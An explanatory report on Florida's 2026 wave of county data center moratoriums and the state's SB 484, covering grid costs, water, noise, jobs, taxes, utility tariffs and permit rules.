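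Florida had at least 11 local data center moratoriums by July 29. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank in Washington, had counted 54 across the country by then, according to S&P Global. Florida accounted for about a fifth of that total if the center included all 11.

### What governments do with the time

Clay's ordinance requires staff to examine the capacity of the electrical grid and consult regional utilities about long-term demand. They must also study which zoning categories would suit data centers, the effects on wetlands, noise and lighting, and the best practices of other governments in Florida and elsewhere. Staff must then recommend zoning regulations, permit requirements, infrastructure standards and environmental safeguards. As in Nassau's draft, the moratorium ends early if new rules take effect.

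Nassau County planned public workshops where experts would explain data centers' effects on the environment, water and electricity, Jacksonville Today reported. Flagler County staff plan to sort data centers by type, according to the Palm Coast Observer. That would let the county treat a small server facility differently from an AI campus. Madison County's draft, as posted by WWALS, directed the county manager to study whether to allow data centers at all, and left open options from lighter regulation to prohibition.

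Palm Beach County commissioners dropped a planned task force of residents on the day they adopted the county's moratorium and decided to hire consultants for up to $2 million instead, according to Hoffman's *Palm Beach County scraps resident task force for AI data centers* (2026). WJNO reported the same day that a consulting firm could cost taxpayers $200,000. The first figure may be a ceiling and the second an estimate, or one of them may be an error.

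Even the lower amount is substantial for a moratorium that Palm Beach's staff estimated would keep only two businesses a year from applying. But more is at stake than two applicants a year, because the new rules will outlast the moratorium and a single large campus could use as much electricity as a city.

On October 27, Lake County commissioners extended their data center moratorium by six months, through June 2027, according to WDBO's *Lake County extends data center moratorium through June 2027* (2026). The original moratorium, adopted in June 2026, probably ran only until December. June reports described it as a 12-month pause, but that would have lasted until about June 2027 without an extension.

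A statement issued after the Lake vote noted that the extension would carry the moratorium past the next legislative session. Its author worried that future state legislation could limit communities' say over where data centers go, and favored a "complete & total ban", but acknowledged that most commissioners supported only a moratorium for now. Lake may therefore be using part of the extension to see what the Legislature does, as well as to write its own rules.

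None of the counties with moratoriums appears to have adopted permanent data center standards by early December 2026. If Bay County's pause was in force by August 6, it will expire by early February 2027 unless commissioners extend it or finish their rules. Most of the one-year moratoriums adopted before August expire between late May and late July 2027, while Leon County's 18-month moratorium runs until about April 2028.

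## What do residents fear, and what does the evidence show?

On November 10, 2026, hundreds of people packed a public workshop in Auburndale, a city between Tampa and Orlando, to challenge developers over how much power and water a proposed hyperscale data center would need, according to Kveglis's *Proposed Auburndale data center draws scrutiny over power demand, water use* (2026). Commander reported that residents took those worries to the City Commission six days later, along with concerns about noise and the site's closeness to homes and schools.

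The evidence supports some of these fears more than others. The data centers of the past decade seem to have done little to raise household electricity rates, but developers now propose much larger ones. Water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Florida has almost no measurements of noise or generator exhaust from large sites. Permanent jobs are the weakest part of the developers' case. Tax revenue could be substantial, though the Florida figures are still projections.

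### Converting megawatts into homes

A data center's yearly electricity use is its maximum draw in megawatts, times its load factor (its average draw as a share of the maximum), times the 8,760 hours in a year. Dividing that by an average home's yearly use gives the number of homes that would together use the same amount of electricity.

The average Florida home used 1,104 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a month in 2024, or 13,248 a year, according to *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table from the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA). That is 28 percent more than the average American home.

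The load factor is less certain. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 38,900 MW of data centers in Texas that draw between 33,000 and 38,000 MW all summer, a load factor of about 85 to 98 percent. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) assumes only 50 percent for centers built in the past decade and notes that new ones take time to reach full use.

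| Maximum draw | Homes at 50% load | Homes at 90% load | Homes at 100% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 MW (Pasco's exemption limit) | 830 | 1,500 | 1,650 |
| 50 MW (the state's "large-scale" threshold) | 16,500 | 29,800 | 33,100 |
| 700 MW (Auburndale at full build) | 231,000 | 417,000 | 463,000 |

One claim is that the Auburndale project would use as much power as up to 500,000 homes. That is somewhat too high for Florida homes, since it would take a 756 MW data center running at full capacity all year to match 500,000 of them. At a 90 percent load factor, the full project would use as much power as about 417,000 Florida homes, and its 350 MW first phase as much as about 208,000. The claim holds for average American homes, which use less power. It also fits the Florida Senate staff's ratio, which implies that a home uses about 11,400 kWh a year.

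Other home counts are far lower. The Texas Tribune reported that a 1,200 MW gas plant planned near Waco could power about 300,000 homes, or 250 per megawatt. At that ratio, 700 MW would power 175,000 homes. The Texas figure probably reflects what homes draw on a hot afternoon with the air conditioning on, which matters for deciding how many power plants to build. The annual figure is better for comparing total energy use.

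Auburndale's center would be very large. The biggest data centers operating in the United States in spring 2026 drew 750 MW or less, according to Suncoast Searchlight. The same outlet put the DeSoto County proposal at 4,000 MW, which at a 90 percent load factor would use as much electricity as 2.4 million homes, or 23 percent of Florida's residential customers.

Developers may never reach these totals. In May 2025 a broker's listing, CommercialCafe's *Central Florida Data Center Campus*, advertised up to 350 MW on the same road in Auburndale, with 50 MW available that year. The current plan's upper figure is twice that 350 MW maximum.

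### Electricity bills

A common fear is that utilities will build power plants and lines for data centers and charge everyone for them. Donalds voiced it in a campaign ad in June, saying data centers "jack up utility rates", Commander reported.

A large new customer can also lower the average electricity rate. Much of a utility's cost is fixed, because it has to pay for plants, poles and wires however much electricity it sells. A customer that pays more than it costs to serve covers some of those fixed costs. But if serving it requires expensive new plants and its payments don't cover them, other customers make up the difference.

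Watten and colleagues estimated which effect was larger from 2015 to 2024. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. Comparing states directly could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect cheap power. The researchers therefore based their estimate on the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. Data centers need fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow interstates. Once the model accounts for population and economic output, the 1947 plan should affect today's electricity prices only through data centers.

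They found that doubling a state's data center capacity lowered average residential rates by about 3.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 12.1 percent. They also calculated that rates fell 6 percent for the average customer between 2019 and 2024, but they used their estimate for the whole decade. Their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is half as large, which would make the fall about 3 percent, or roughly $4 a month on the average Florida bill of $156.

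The study is stronger evidence that data centers did not raise rates than that they lowered them. Its simpler comparisons, which don't use the highway plan, found effects close to zero. Florida's own experience also contributes very little to the main estimate, because that estimate compares states within a region and Florida is a region by itself in the model.

Other studies of past rates mostly agree that the effect was small:

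- Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that states with spikes in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 saw lower prices overall, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Poles, wires and other equipment did more to raise rates.
- A Georgia Tech working paper found a small average increase in a subset of US counties after their first data center arrived, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by an energy consulting firm.
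- New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), at Rutgers University, compared ZIP codes that gained a data center with others that had similar bills beforehand. Bills rose about $0.90 a month more where a data center opened, a difference that was not statistically significant. But Rutgers' Bloustein School noted some increases four to five years after opening, which is plausible because utilities pass on construction costs slowly.

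Virginia has more data centers than any other state, so it is the most useful test of a large concentration. In *The Load Factor Effect* (2026), commissioned by the data center developer CloudHQ, E3 modeled the system of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, with and without its unanticipated data center growth. E3 reported that residential rates were higher without the data centers in 98 percent of more than 2,000 scenarios, and that the growth saved the average customer $2 a month in the middle scenario. An earlier E3 study for the state legislature's audit commission, which had less of a stake in the answer, found no past cost shift to Virginia households.

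The evidence is less reassuring where electricity supply is already tight. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when needed. E3 estimated that growth in demand, mostly from data centers, caused about half of the price increase between PJM's 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions. A Columbia University literature review, *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, found that average electricity prices roughly tracked inflation from 2019 to 2024 and then outpaced it in 2025, for various regional reasons, not only demand.

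Price forecasts are even worse for very large additions of data centers. Zhou and colleagues modeled 371 announced Texas projects, which would add demand equal to almost half the state's current summer peak. In their main scenario, household electricity cost 1.64 cents more per kWh during the summer half of the year, or about $18 a month for a home with average Florida use. Higher wholesale prices caused about two thirds of the increase, and new transmission lines caused the rest. Allowing gas plants next to the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents.

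Florida won't follow the Texas model closely, because Texas retailers buy power in a market where prices jump when supply is short, while Florida's large utilities own most of their plants and charge rates that the PSC approves. Georgia is a closer comparison because Georgia Power works similarly. A company spokesperson said data center growth was part of the reason it could freeze base rates for three years, according to Axios' *Georgia electricity costs rise amid data center boom* (2025). But a critic wrote in an Atlanta Journal-Constitution opinion article, *Data center expansion in Georgia has implications for consumers' power bills* (2026), that households and small businesses began paying some of the data centers' fuel costs on June 1, 2026. Both claims can be true because Georgia Power bills for fuel separately from base rates.

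Confidential contracts can also hide who pays for a project. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) reports that Harvard researchers were particularly concerned about deals that give technology companies discounts while concealing the full cost.

Another risk is that a data center never opens, or opens half empty. Watten and colleagues warn that if utilities build for demand that doesn't arrive, rates will rise because fixed costs will be spread over fewer kilowatt-hours. They suggest long-term contracts or minimum bills for large customers. This matters in Florida because some of the largest proposals are speculative. In an April 2026 letter, the state's commerce secretary, J. Alex Kelly, pointed out that the developer of a huge project in Fort Meade, in southern Polk County, had not disclosed who would operate it (FloridaCommerce, 2026).

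The industry says new data centers can bring their own power supply. Robert Montejo, a lawyer who represents developers, told S&P Global that many projects include on-site generation, batteries and direct investment in transmission. SB 484 also aims to protect other customers from the cost of serving large ones. How well it does so will be a better guide to Florida bills than national averages from a period when data centers were smaller.

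### Water

Most data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which loses most of the water to the air, according to *Data Center Development* (2026), a report by the managed-growth advocacy group 1000 Friends of Florida. A closed-loop system still has to release its heat outdoors, but if it uses fans and chillers instead of evaporation, the center needs little water after the first fill.

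The developer of Auburndale's data center estimates that it would use about 4,665 gallons of water a day. Much larger figures circulate in Florida, up to 300,000 gallons a day for an average data center and as much as 5 million for some large ones. The Auburndale estimate is about a 64th of the first figure and less than a thousandth of the second. Washington County News attributed both figures to the Florida Water & Pollution Control Operators Association but gave no year, sample or original study, so it is unclear where they originated.

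The figures of 300,000 and 5 million gallons of water a day are both reasonable for evaporative cooling, but they describe data centers of very different sizes. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.6 kWh of heat, and a data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat. So 300,000 gallons a day would cool a center of about 30 MW by evaporation alone, and 5 million gallons would cool one of about 540 MW.

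At 350 MW, Auburndale's center would need about 3.2 million gallons of water a day to cool itself by evaporation. The developer estimates it will use 4,665 gallons a day, which could remove about 0.1 percent of the heat. That estimate is believable only if the center uses almost no water for cooling and the 4,665 gallons go mainly to restrooms and similar uses. A city that wants to rely on the estimate could write a daily limit into its approval.

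Fort Meade shows why residents might want that in writing. In early discussions, the project was expected to use 140,000 gallons of water a day. The developer later said it would use 50,000, all for everyday operations such as bathrooms and none for cooling, according to WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer* (2026). The development agreement calls for a closed loop. A speaker for the project said the loop's water might eventually have to be replaced by truck, but didn't say how much or how often. Kelly called the 50,000-gallon estimate "woefully underestimated" for a building of 4.4 million square feet, though the letter gives no calculation. A closed loop could make the estimate realistic, because floor area has little effect on water use when no water evaporates.

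Saving water this way takes more electricity, because chillers and fans must remove the heat that evaporation would have removed. An industry directory, Baxtel's *Carrier-Neutral Data Center*, lists what appears to be the Auburndale project with a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, meaning that the site uses 1.3 times as much electricity as its computers alone. Cooling and other overhead would then use about 160 of the site's 700 MW, more than three times the state's threshold for a large-scale data center. An evaporative system would probably use less electricity, but Florida's humid air limits how well it works.

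Even modest amounts of water can be hard to find in central Florida. Fort Meade, Auburndale and Haines City are in Polk County, which is part of the Central Florida Water Initiative. Regulators plan jointly across this area because its groundwater is nearing its limits. Kelly warned that the area's rules might prohibit any more industrial or commercial water for Fort Meade, including the 50,000 gallons. In June, a Haines City project stalled because the fast-growing city did not have enough water for it, according to Bayron's *Haines City data center project stalled by water capacity shortage* (2026).

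Drought makes the problem worse, since evaporative cooling systems need the most water in hot weather, when lawns and farms do too. Sarasota Magazine's *Data Debate* reports that North Port residents asked whether a data center there would strain water supplies during droughts and hurricanes. A yearly average can hide the peak in demand, so a daily maximum is more useful for judging a project.

Some critics also worry about chemicals in the cooling liquid. One told WUSF (2026) that cooling systems often use PFOS, a long-lasting chemical that can raise the risk of some cancers. The claim was general and included no measurements from a Florida site. A county could check the claim by requiring developers to list their coolants and say how they will dispose of them.

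### Noise and generator emissions

Residents in North Port warned of constant noise from cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators, and of diesel exhaust and light at night. A critic told WUSF that the noise could affect thinking, stress and the heart. Those effects depend on how loud the noise is at people's homes, and Florida has no operating hyperscale AI center where anyone could measure it.

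Sound from a single source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so equipment that measures 65 decibels at 500 feet would produce about 50 at half a mile and 30, roughly a whisper, at five miles. Nan Thompson, an opponent in the Panhandle, told Washington County News that people within about five miles of some large data centers had reported concerns about noise and light. Light might well be visible that far away on a dark night, but ordinary equipment noise is unlikely to carry five miles. Noise is a much more serious concern for people living a few hundred feet away, especially because cooling fans run all night.

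Diesel backup generators normally run only during tests and power outages. A hurricane could keep them running for days while neighbors without power have their windows open. Large batteries could cover short outages but probably not a long one.

Gas plants that supply a center every day are a bigger source of pollution, but they are also one of the main ways to protect households from higher bills. When Zhou and colleagues allowed gas generation beside the Texas data centers, their model added 26,900 MW at 44 of 51 locations. This nearly halved the increase in household costs but would put power plants near many more people. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over alleged unpermitted gas turbines* covered a dispute over gas turbines at a $19.4 billion facility, where groups also complained of noise. Donalds's proposal that data centers supply their own power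 could bring the same conflict to Florida.

Developers usually answer that they will choose industrial sites away from homes, as Miltenberger did in Pasco. This is a good answer where it is true, and zoning can enforce it with minimum distances and noise limits at the property line. Officials interviewed for the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*, a guide for local governments, said complaints used to be about specific problems such as noise, air pollution and closeness to homes, but had recently broadened into opposition to data centers in general. Rules on noise and distance can settle the specific complaints but are unlikely to satisfy people who object to any data center.

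### Jobs and taxes

"Data centers aren't a job creator," Pinellas County Commissioner Kathleen Peters said in WUSF's *Pinellas commissioner seeks to block data centers despite state law*. State Commerce Secretary Kelly largely agrees about permanent jobs. The developer of Fort Meade's data center projected more than 450 jobs at the center itself. Kelly called this "most likely a severe over projection" because hyperscale centers rely on small teams of local technicians and remote workers. Kelly's letter suggests that most of the 450 would be temporary construction jobs, and adds that data centers create far fewer jobs at other businesses than factories do.

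Construction work still has some value, particularly if it lasts for years, but the workers may come from elsewhere and leave when the building is finished. Georgia Tech researchers Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found that most of the economic gains from data centers went to metropolitan counties, while many rural counties saw only limited improvement, according to Benzinga. Several of Florida's largest proposals are in rural places such as Fort Meade and DeSoto County.

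Taxes are a stronger argument, because a data center holds a lot of expensive equipment and adds few children to local schools. The Auburndale developer projects $1 billion in new tax revenue for the city over 15 years, or about $67 million a year. Florida's constitution limits a city's ordinary property tax to $10 per $1,000 of taxable value. At that rate, the project would need an average taxable value of $6.7 billion to produce all of the revenue from property tax, and more at a lower rate. The Texas Tribune valued the project near Waco, which includes the 1,200 MW gas plant, at about $10 billion, so $6.7 billion is possible for 700 MW. But servers lose value quickly, and the owner would have to keep replacing them to maintain the tax base. Taxes on electricity might supply part of the revenue.

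Tax breaks can reduce the revenue too. Prince William County, Virginia, taxed data center equipment at $1.25 per $100 of value and most other business and personal property at $3.70, according to the county's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022). The lower rate probably helped attract the industry, but the county collected about a third as much on each dollar of equipment as it would have at the higher rate. In Fort Meade, the developer promised the city a $10 million contribution. Kelly wrote that this was an early payment of property taxes rather than new revenue, and that the agreement also gave the developer tax credits.

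No hyperscale AI center in Florida has yet produced tax revenue to compare with these projections. A local government can still ask for minimum payments in the development agreement so that it doesn't bear the whole loss if the project ends up smaller than planned.

### The case against moratoriums

Jenn Pellegrino, president of the advocacy group Defend Forgotten America Action, argued that Citrus County's moratorium would "shut the door on billions of dollars in private investment" and deprive the county of hundreds of well-paid jobs and new tax revenue. Pellegrino told Costeines that the revenue could lower the burden on working families and pay for infrastructure, and that SB 484 already protects ratepayers and the environment. Christopher Lloyd, a consultant who spoke at a February economic development summit in St. Petersburg, said Pinellas had to be ready to attract AI investment to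 stay competitive, WUSF reported. Montejo similarly says that broad moratoriums create uncertainty and send developers to places with more predictable rules.

Pellegrino's example, Fort Meade, is a poor one. The statement called it a model of responsible development that would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, but Kelly had questioned its water, power, jobs and revenue figures a month earlier. Kelly serves under DeSantis, whose new law Pellegrino praised in the same statement.

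The evidence gives a county little reason to expect harm from a data center that is on industrial land far from homes, uses closed-loop cooling, and pays the full cost of its power. The center could also bring in considerable taxes, even if it employed only a few dozen people. A moratorium without exceptions delays this kind of project for as long as it delays a speculative campus with no named operator. If the developer builds in another county instead, the first county loses the tax revenue, but its residents may still share any grid costs if the same utility serves both counties.

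However, a county without rules for data centers may struggle to tell good projects from bad ones or to hold developers to their promises. Even officials with years of data center experience told the Federation of American Scientists that they had learned about community benefit agreements only in the previous six months. In these contracts, a developer commits to specific local benefits.

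## What does Florida's 2026 data center law require?

SB 484 sets statewide rules for some of the terms that counties would otherwise have to negotiate with each developer. Investor-owned utilities must charge their largest customers the full cost of serving them. Large data centers face extra conditions on water permits, and data center projects can no longer get a second year of confidentiality. Local governments keep control of land use.

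The law sets out how utilities must bill customers of 50 MW or more and requires water managers to give large data centers a permit if they pass certain tests, according to the Florida Senate's enacted text. David Miltenberger told Pasco's commissioners that the law bans data centers of 50 MW or more, but it does not, and neither rule would make sense if it did.

### How the bill passed, and what lawmakers dropped

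SB 484 went through three Senate committees and passed the full Senate 37–0 on February 26. At 10 p.m. on March 10, Representative Griffitts filed an amendment that replaced the bill's entire text, and the House passed the new version 92–16 the next day. The Senate accepted it 31–6 on March 13, according to the Florida Senate's bill history.

The most important provision left out of the final law was a ban on public agencies signing nondisclosure agreements that kept certain information from the public. LobbyTools' *SB 484 Data Centers* (2026) describes the ban in an earlier version of the bill. A later draft, the Florida Senate's *CS for CS for SB 484* (2026), would have let the Attorney General or a local state attorney sue to collect fines for violations.

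House Bill 1007, the House's version, included setbacks, which are minimum distances between a data center and other land uses. The House set that bill aside after passing SB 484, and the final law has no setbacks. A county that wants to keep data centers away from homes must therefore set the distance in its own code.

In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis called for a law that would protect households from data center costs and let local governments refuse hyperscale projects. He signed SB 484 on May 7, 2026, at Florida Polytechnic University in Lakeland (Meszaros, *How does a new law protect Floridians from footing data center electric bills?*, 2026). A month earlier, his commerce secretary had criticized the Fort Meade project, so the administration was skeptical of at least some large proposals, though it still allowed developers to make them.

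The section on local authority took effect that day, along with the definitions of a data center and a large-scale data center. The rest took effect on July 1. Local governments could therefore already rely on the section when Citrus County adopted its moratorium on May 26.

Under that section, local governments "shall maintain the authority" to plan and regulate land use for large load customers. This wording preserves existing powers rather than granting new ones, and whether it overrides SB 180's limits on new local rules is a separate legal question. The section also prevents developers from using another Florida statute, which makes electric substations a permitted use in most zoning districts, as a shortcut for data centers. A large data center campus often needs its own substation, but under SB 484 a large load customer cannot count as a substation under that statute.

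### Which customers the electricity rules cover

The electricity rules apply to every large load customer, not only data centers. The 50 MW test uses a 15-minute average, so a very short spike may not count. If a data center drawing a steady 48 MW jumps to 60 MW for two minutes, its average is 49.6 MW, just under the threshold. A three-minute jump would raise the average to 50.4 MW and put the center over the threshold.

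A customer cannot avoid the rules by splitting the load at one location into several smaller connections, but a developer could still plan a 49 MW site. Whether the rules apply depends on the load that the customer or utility expects. The law does not specify what happens if a site expected to draw 49 MW later grows past 50 MW, though a utility could cover that case in its tariff.

Data centers below the threshold pay ordinary commercial rates. For example, the new electricity rules would not have applied to Miltenberger's 19.9 MW project in Pasco.

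Factories, mines and steel mills can also reach 50 MW, so the steelmaker Nucor and the mining company PCS Phosphate joined the first case under the law. That case will set terms for them as well as for data centers.

Utilities also may not knowingly supply a customer of 50 MW or more that is a "foreign entity". The term covers businesses owned or controlled by the government of a "foreign country of concern", businesses organized or based in such a country, and their subsidiaries. Another Florida statute lists the countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. SB 484 presumes control when an owner has at least 25 percent of the votes or profits. An American company with a few private Chinese investors would normally fall outside the definition.

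The law forbids any tariff or contract that would interfere with a utility's ability to reduce or cut off a large customer's power in an emergency to keep the grid stable, limit an outage or protect the public. It does not require utilities to cut off data centers before homes, so the order depends on each utility's emergency plans.

### Who pays if a data center leaves early

Under SB 484, tariffs must "reasonably ensure" that each large load customer pays its own full cost of service. That cost includes the connection, any additional transmission lines and power plants, and their operation and maintenance. Other customers must not bear the risk that a large load customer fails to pay.

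A simplified example shows why the risk of nonpayment needs its own rule. Suppose a utility spends $90 million on a substation and lines for a new data center and plans to recover the money from the center over 15 years, at $6 million a year. The center needs only half the power it requested, and it closes after five years. No other customer needs the substation, so regulators let the utility recover the remaining money from its one million household customers.

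If the data center pays only for the power it uses, it pays $3 million a year, or $15 million before it closes. The remaining $75 million comes to $75 per household. The table shows how different contract terms would change that amount, not counting interest.

| Contract terms | Data center pays | Left unpaid | Cost per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for actual use only | $15 million | $75 million | $75 |
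| Minimum bill of 80% | $24 million | $66 million | $66 |
| Minimum bill, exit fee and $40 million in collateral | $64 million | $26 million | $26 |
| Minimum bill, exit fee and $66 million in collateral | $90 million | None | None |

A minimum bill makes the center pay for at least 80 percent of the power it reserved, even if it uses less. This raises its payments to $4.8 million a year but doesn't cover the ten years after it closes. An exit fee covers those years by requiring the center to pay the remaining $66 million when it closes.

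However, a company that closes a data center may be bankrupt. In the last two rows it is, so the utility can collect only the collateral, which might be a cash deposit or a bank's promise to pay. If the utility asked for $40 million in collateral, it is still $26 million short. SB 484 forbids charging other customers for the shortfall, so the utility must either demand enough collateral at the start or let its shareholders take the loss.

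The PSC may approve all three protections. It may also let a utility require the customer to pay for construction in advance, which would remove the problem in this example. The utility could return some of that money over time. The other tools on the law's list are demand charges, which depend on the most power a customer draws; charges for additional generation; and minimum load factors, which require a customer to use its capacity steadily. All of these tools are optional, so utilities and the PSC still have to decide which to use and how strict to make them.

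### The dispute over Duke's tariff

The law left the details to the PSC, as FSU College of Law notes in *Who Pays for the Grid?*. Duke Energy Florida's tariff was the first to come before the PSC. Trierweiler, the state's public counsel, represents customers of investor-owned utilities. He hoped the case would produce "a template for what does meet the requirements", the Miami Herald reported.

Duke had proposed an earlier tariff in September 2025, with a separate rate schedule for large customers. Trierweiler said it could raise other customers' bills. Duke answered that residential rates had not spiked in parts of Virginia and Georgia with huge new data centers, according to Ritchie's *Duke points to Virginia, Georgia to defend proposed data center rates* (2026). After the Legislature passed SB 484, Duke withdrew this tariff and filed a new one on April 22, about two weeks before DeSantis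 signed the bill.

Guffey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), who work for the PSC, describe the new terms in *Petition for a limited proceeding to approve large load tariff*. Customers of 50 MW or more would have to accept:

- a minimum contract length and a minimum monthly bill
- a security requirement and terms for leaving early
- a "system impact fee" that Duke would not refund
- payment in advance of the full estimated cost of extending service to the site

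Large customers already on Duke's system at the end of 2025 would be exempt.

The new tariff does not include a rate for large customers. They would pay Duke's existing general business rates until its next rate case, when Duke expects to create a rate class for them. Duke's current rate settlement runs through December 2027, so a separate rate may not take effect until 2028.

The main objection became that the petition set no specific rate. Public counsel and the advocacy group Florida Rising cited this, among other reasons, when they asked the PSC to dismiss it. At the August hearing, Trierweiler said the proposal "doesn't attempt to comply with the most basic provisions" of the law. Duke replied that its other terms were enough to protect customers for now, according to DiGangi's *Duke Energy Florida asks to punt on rate for large load customers* (2026). Meszaros (2026) reported in *Florida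 utility regulators will decide if Duke Energy's data center tariff protects residents* that Duke also said shareholders would cover the costs if a data center could not pay them.

These answers work better for a data center that leaves than for one that stays. Existing rates reflect the average cost of a system that Duke built over decades, but a very large customer may require new power plants that cost more. Suppose the new plants cost 3 cents more per kWh than the existing rate recovers. A 100 MW data center with a 90 percent load factor uses about 788 million kWh a year, so the shortfall would be about $24 million a year. That is four times the annual cost of the substation in the earlier example, and it would recur every year even if the center paid its bills on time. The system impact fee might cover some of the shortfall, but a rate based on the cost of new generation would address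 it directly. SB 484 includes "incremental generation" in the cost that each large customer must bear, which gives the public counsel a strong argument for such a rate.

The law set an October 2026 deadline for compliant tariffs and makes no exception for utilities between rate cases. Duke does have a practical reason to wait for its next rate case. Regulators would then examine the costs of every class of customer together, and Duke cannot yet know how much power its future large customers will use.

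### What the PSC has decided

On June 2, the Florida Public Service Commission suspended Duke's tariff to give its staff time to review it (*Vote Sheet*, 2026). On July 28, the commissioners refused to dismiss the petition, finding that the case raised factual questions that needed a hearing (*Order Denying Office of Public Counsel's and Florida Rising, Inc.'s Joint Motion*, 2026). At that point they had not decided whether the tariff complied. They held the hearing on August 25.

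By October 20 the PSC had received more than 4,400 public comments in the case. Guffey and colleagues note that most of the letters object to rate increases by Duke and Florida Power & Light and encourage clean energy, so the total is weaker evidence about the tariff than it may seem.

In their October 22 memo, the staff gave commissioners three options for a vote on November 3: approve the tariff, deny it, or deny it and let Duke file changes. The staff suggested changes to the security requirement, the range of contract terms Duke may negotiate, and the tariff's limitation to "firm" load, which is the power a utility commits to supply without planned interruptions. If only firm load counted toward the 50 MW threshold, a data center might avoid the policy by accepting interruptions to part of its supply.

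Depending on the vote, Duke may already have an approved tariff or may be rewriting it. The memo also lists a deadline of December 22, eight months after Duke filed. Florida law generally lets the PSC withhold new rates for at most eight months while it decides a case.

### The other utilities

SB 484 required every investor-owned electric utility to file a tariff by October 1. In *TECO files state plan to protect power customers from data centers* (2026), Arradondo reported on October 2 that Tampa Electric and other Florida power companies had filed plans to keep data centers from raising household bills. The law sets no deadline for approving the tariffs, so a developer could ask for power before the PSC has settled the terms.

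Florida Power & Light, the state's largest utility, already had rates for large customers when DeSantis signed SB 484. The PSC had approved them almost six months earlier, in November 2025, with a settlement of the company's rate case. They require 20-year contracts and include a charge for additional generation. The generation charge brings them closer to the new law than Duke's proposal, which has no separate charge for generation and leaves the rate to be set later.

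The rules do not apply to city utilities or electric cooperatives, because Florida's definition of a "public utility" excludes both. City utilities include JEA in Jacksonville, the Orlando Utilities Commission, Gainesville Regional Utilities, Lakeland Electric and Tallahassee's utility. The cooperatives include Withlacoochee River Electric Cooperative, which serves much of Pasco and Hernando counties. Roughly a quarter of Floridians live in areas where SB 484 does not guarantee that a large data center will pay its own costs.

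City councils and cooperative boards can adopt the same protections, and they have good reason to, since one 100 MW customer is a much bigger risk for a small utility than for Florida Power & Light. But SB 484 does not require them to, and its bar on supplying foreign entities does not cover their utilities either. Whether a county can rely on the state's electricity rules therefore depends on which utility would serve the site.

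### Water permits

The water rules apply to large-scale data centers regardless of which utility supplies their electricity. A water management district, or the state Department of Environmental Protection, must refuse a water permit if the proposed use would harm the area's water resources or if the local zoning regulations and comprehensive plan prohibit the use. A developer therefore cannot get a multi-year water permit for a site where the county prohibits data centers and then use the permit to press the county to change its rules.

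A permanent ban such as Walton County's would probably trigger the zoning rule. It is less clear whether a moratorium would, because a moratorium usually stops the county from processing applications without changing the list of permitted uses. A developer might also argue that the word "and" means the zoning code and the comprehensive plan must both prohibit the use.

A district must issue a consumptive use permit to any applicant that passes the ordinary tests, even if the district's board dislikes data centers.

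The bigger changes are procedural. A district must hold a hearing before it approves any permit for a large-scale data center. It must also treat any later request to change the permit, however small the change, like a new application. For other users, the district can approve changes involving less than 100,000 gallons a day without a hearing.

Data centers that ask for an average of 100,000 gallons a day or more must also list all their water sources, uses and losses. Their applications need a conservation plan that includes recycling the cooling water before disposal, repairing leaks, installing efficient fixtures and training employees.

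In practice, whether a data center exceeds the threshold depends on how it cools its equipment. A 50 MW center running at full capacity would need about 460,000 gallons a day to cool itself by evaporation alone, well above the threshold. A closed-loop center could stay far below it. The developers' current estimates for Auburndale and Fort Meade are both below the threshold, so neither project would have to submit the additional information if those figures are right. Fort Meade's developer would have had to submit it under an earlier estimate of 140,000 gallons. Developers with low estimates are exempt, even though the information would be most useful for checking a surprisingly low estimate.

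Districts must require reclaimed water in place of some or all of the groundwater or surface water if five conditions hold:

- A suitable, permitted supply is available.
- A line with enough capacity and quality reaches the property boundary.
- The data center is able to use that line.
- Using the water is environmentally, economically and technically feasible.
- Its use would not conflict with the center's permit for discharging water.

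The Florida Senate's legislative summary, *CS/CS/SB 484* (2026), says the law "authorizes" districts to require reclaimed water, but the enacted text says they "shall" require it. The property boundary condition limits how often the rule will apply, since a developer who picks a rural site with no reclaimed water line nearby does not have to build one.

The permit rules also have less effect on a data center that buys its water from a city, because the city usually holds the withdrawal permit and the data center may not need its own. The city can still set conditions when it agrees to supply the water.

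### How long a project can stay confidential

A company considering a data center in Florida can still keep its plans confidential for up to 12 months. SB 484 ended only the option of extending that period for another 12 months, according to both the Senate's summary and the enacted text. Some accounts incorrectly say that the law ended the confidentiality itself.

The confusion may come from earlier drafts that would have banned nondisclosure agreements. The final law instead changes an existing exemption from Florida's public records law. To use it, a company must ask an economic development agency in writing to keep its plans confidential before signing an incentive agreement. Confidentiality lasts 12 months from when the agency receives the request, but ends sooner if the information becomes public some other way.

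A company that made its request on August 1, 2026 could keep its plans for a data center confidential until August 1, 2027 at the latest. For most other kinds of business, the agency could extend confidentiality to August 1, 2028 if the company was still considering Florida. The one-year limit applies to data centers of any size.

Twelve months is still long enough for a developer to choose a site, negotiate for land and talk with officials before residents hear about it. Most of the county moratoriums last about as long. A county that learns of a project only when the developer applies for zoning may have little time to prepare, which helps explain why places without a known project have adopted moratoriums.

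### The state study

The Legislature's research office, the Office of Program Policy Analysis and Government Accountability, must hire outside researchers to study large-scale data centers. The study must cover economic development and tax revenue; land, water and other natural resources; energy use and its effect on rates; and public health and safety. The researchers must also identify issues specific to Florida and recommend where data centers should go and how to reduce any harm.

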